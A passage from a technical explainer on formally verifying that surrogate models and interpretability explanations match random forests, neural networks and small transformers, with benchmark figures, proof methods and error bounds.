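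Hardness results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are solvable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that solvers for such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. Vidal and colleagues built exact surrogates for random forests of ten trees, each up to three levels deep, on six datasets with up to 17 features. Finding the shallowest exact tree took about seven seconds on average.

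A faster version of their method doesn't require the tree to be as small as possible. It samples 1,000 cells in a region, and if the forest gives them all the same output, a solver either proves that the whole region has that output or finds an exception. If it finds one, the method splits the region and continues. The method took 0.3 seconds on average, and the resulting tree is still exactly equal to the forest.

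These surrogates match the forests on every input, but most are hard to read. The shallowest exact trees had 567 leaves on average, whereas the ten trees in a forest had 51 in total. Many of the extra leaves describe inputs that don't occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training cases on only one side, which left 33 leaves on average. The pruned trees still match the forests on all the training cases, but they are no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs.

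Average accuracy on new cases hardly changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but that doesn't measure how often a pruned tree disagrees with its forest. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the two must disagree on at least 0.7% of cases. A bank that prunes an exact tree to make it readable has to go back to testing d on fresh queries.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network usually has too many cells to list, so verification tools work with whole regions of inputs. To prove that f and g stay within ε of each other, a tool does roughly this:

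1. Join f and g into one network that receives a single input and outputs f(x) − g(x).
2. Take a region of inputs and calculate bounds on the difference that hold everywhere in it.
3. If the bounds lie within ±ε, the proof for that region is complete.
4. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, or split it and repeat.

The bounds can be much wider than the true difference. Suppose f(x) and g(x) both equal x, for x between 0 and 1. A tool that bounds each function separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for both, so it bounds the difference by ±1, even though the true difference is 0. Splitting the interval into 1,024 equal pieces tightens the bound to about ±0.001, but with more inputs the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable. Tools designed for comparing networks track the difference itself from layer to layer. On one family of digit-recognition networks, the tool in *Revisiting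 Differential Verification* (2024) proved about 35 times as many equivalences as a general-purpose verifier.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that is very close to the problem of testing a surrogate. The model f steers a taxiing aircraft and has 203,000 parameters. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The surrogate is a set of linear formulas, each for its own region. The tools have to prove that

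A·x + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

for every x in the region. Other networks in the competition have up to 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. For that largest network, an image classifier, some of the tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

Rounding can affect the verdict too, because many verification methods treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round. Since 2026 the competition has counted a counterexample as a full refutation only if a fixed reference program reproduces the violation exactly. If the program's output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. When f and g differ by about as much as the rounding error, testers have to decide whether they are comparing the formulas or the programs that run them.

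*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses such a tool to find circuits in small image networks. It compares circuits that match the network on sampled images with circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the network on all slightly altered versions of those images. The table gives the share of circuits found by sampling that also meet the second condition, and the average time each method takes to find a circuit.

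| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, at 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for digits. The sampled circuits may still be right about most altered images, because one bad image anywhere in the region makes a circuit fail, and a random alteration might almost never produce it. The proof bounds the maximum distance, which matters if someone may choose inputs to cause a failure.

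In language models, proofs have so far covered single layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies replacement networks, which researchers substitute for parts of a model because their features are easier to interpret. For each layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest gap between the replacement and the original over a region of activations around a given sentence and its paraphrases. They got the lower bound from an attack that searches for inputs where the gap is large, and the upper bound from a proof. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just a result of the verifier's imprecision.

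Training a replacement for one middle layer with verification in mind lowered its proven limit by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff also verified replacements in Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. But they can't yet combine the proofs for individual layers into a proof about a whole model, because every possible output of one layer has to fall inside the region verified for the next, and those regions are still too small.

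### Using the explanation to shorten the proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance bounds for whole models, though very small ones, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

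The natural surrogate for such a model is "output the largest number". Since this is also the correct answer, the model's accuracy is the same thing as the surrogate's fidelity, which is not true of most surrogates. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so it is possible to check them all. The other proofs use what the researchers know about the model to avoid most of that work:

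| Proof | Proven fidelity, average of 151 models | Largest possible d | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.9992 (exact) | 0.08% | 2^47 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | 4.7% | 2^25 |
| Also approximate how the model handles small numbers and combines its parts | 0.702 | 29.8% | 2^21 |

The second proof uses a fact about one-layer models of this kind. For any input, there are simpler inputs that keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places with at most one further number from it. If the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original input. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than a complete check.

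The surrogate is equally good in all three rows, but the proven fidelity falls because the shorter proofs use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out. In one group of proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation better. A compact proof therefore gives some evidence of how well the explanation captures the model's internal workings, which a comparison of outputs can't provide.

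Worst-case assumptions become very costly in deeper models. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a general bound for a transformer in which a replacement for block i is off by at most ε_i. If block i can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor L_i, then

total error ≤ Σ ε_i × (product of L_j over all later blocks j)

With twelve blocks, an error of 0.01 in each and no magnification, the total error is at most 0.12. If every block can double a difference, the bound is 41. The true error may be much smaller, but proving that requires knowing why the errors don't combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

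*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers of a network with one set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to be informative for the whole model.

Proof works on much larger models when f and g share most of their structure. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether two software libraries compute the same function when they run the same language model, though neither program is easier to read than the other. The method matches intermediate results in the two programs, looks for a general rule that explains each match, and uses the rules to work forward to the output. A solver proves some of the rules. Where a calculation is inside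 a specialised routine that the method can't inspect, it uses random tests instead, so the verdict is only partly a proof. The method found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones that developers later confirmed.
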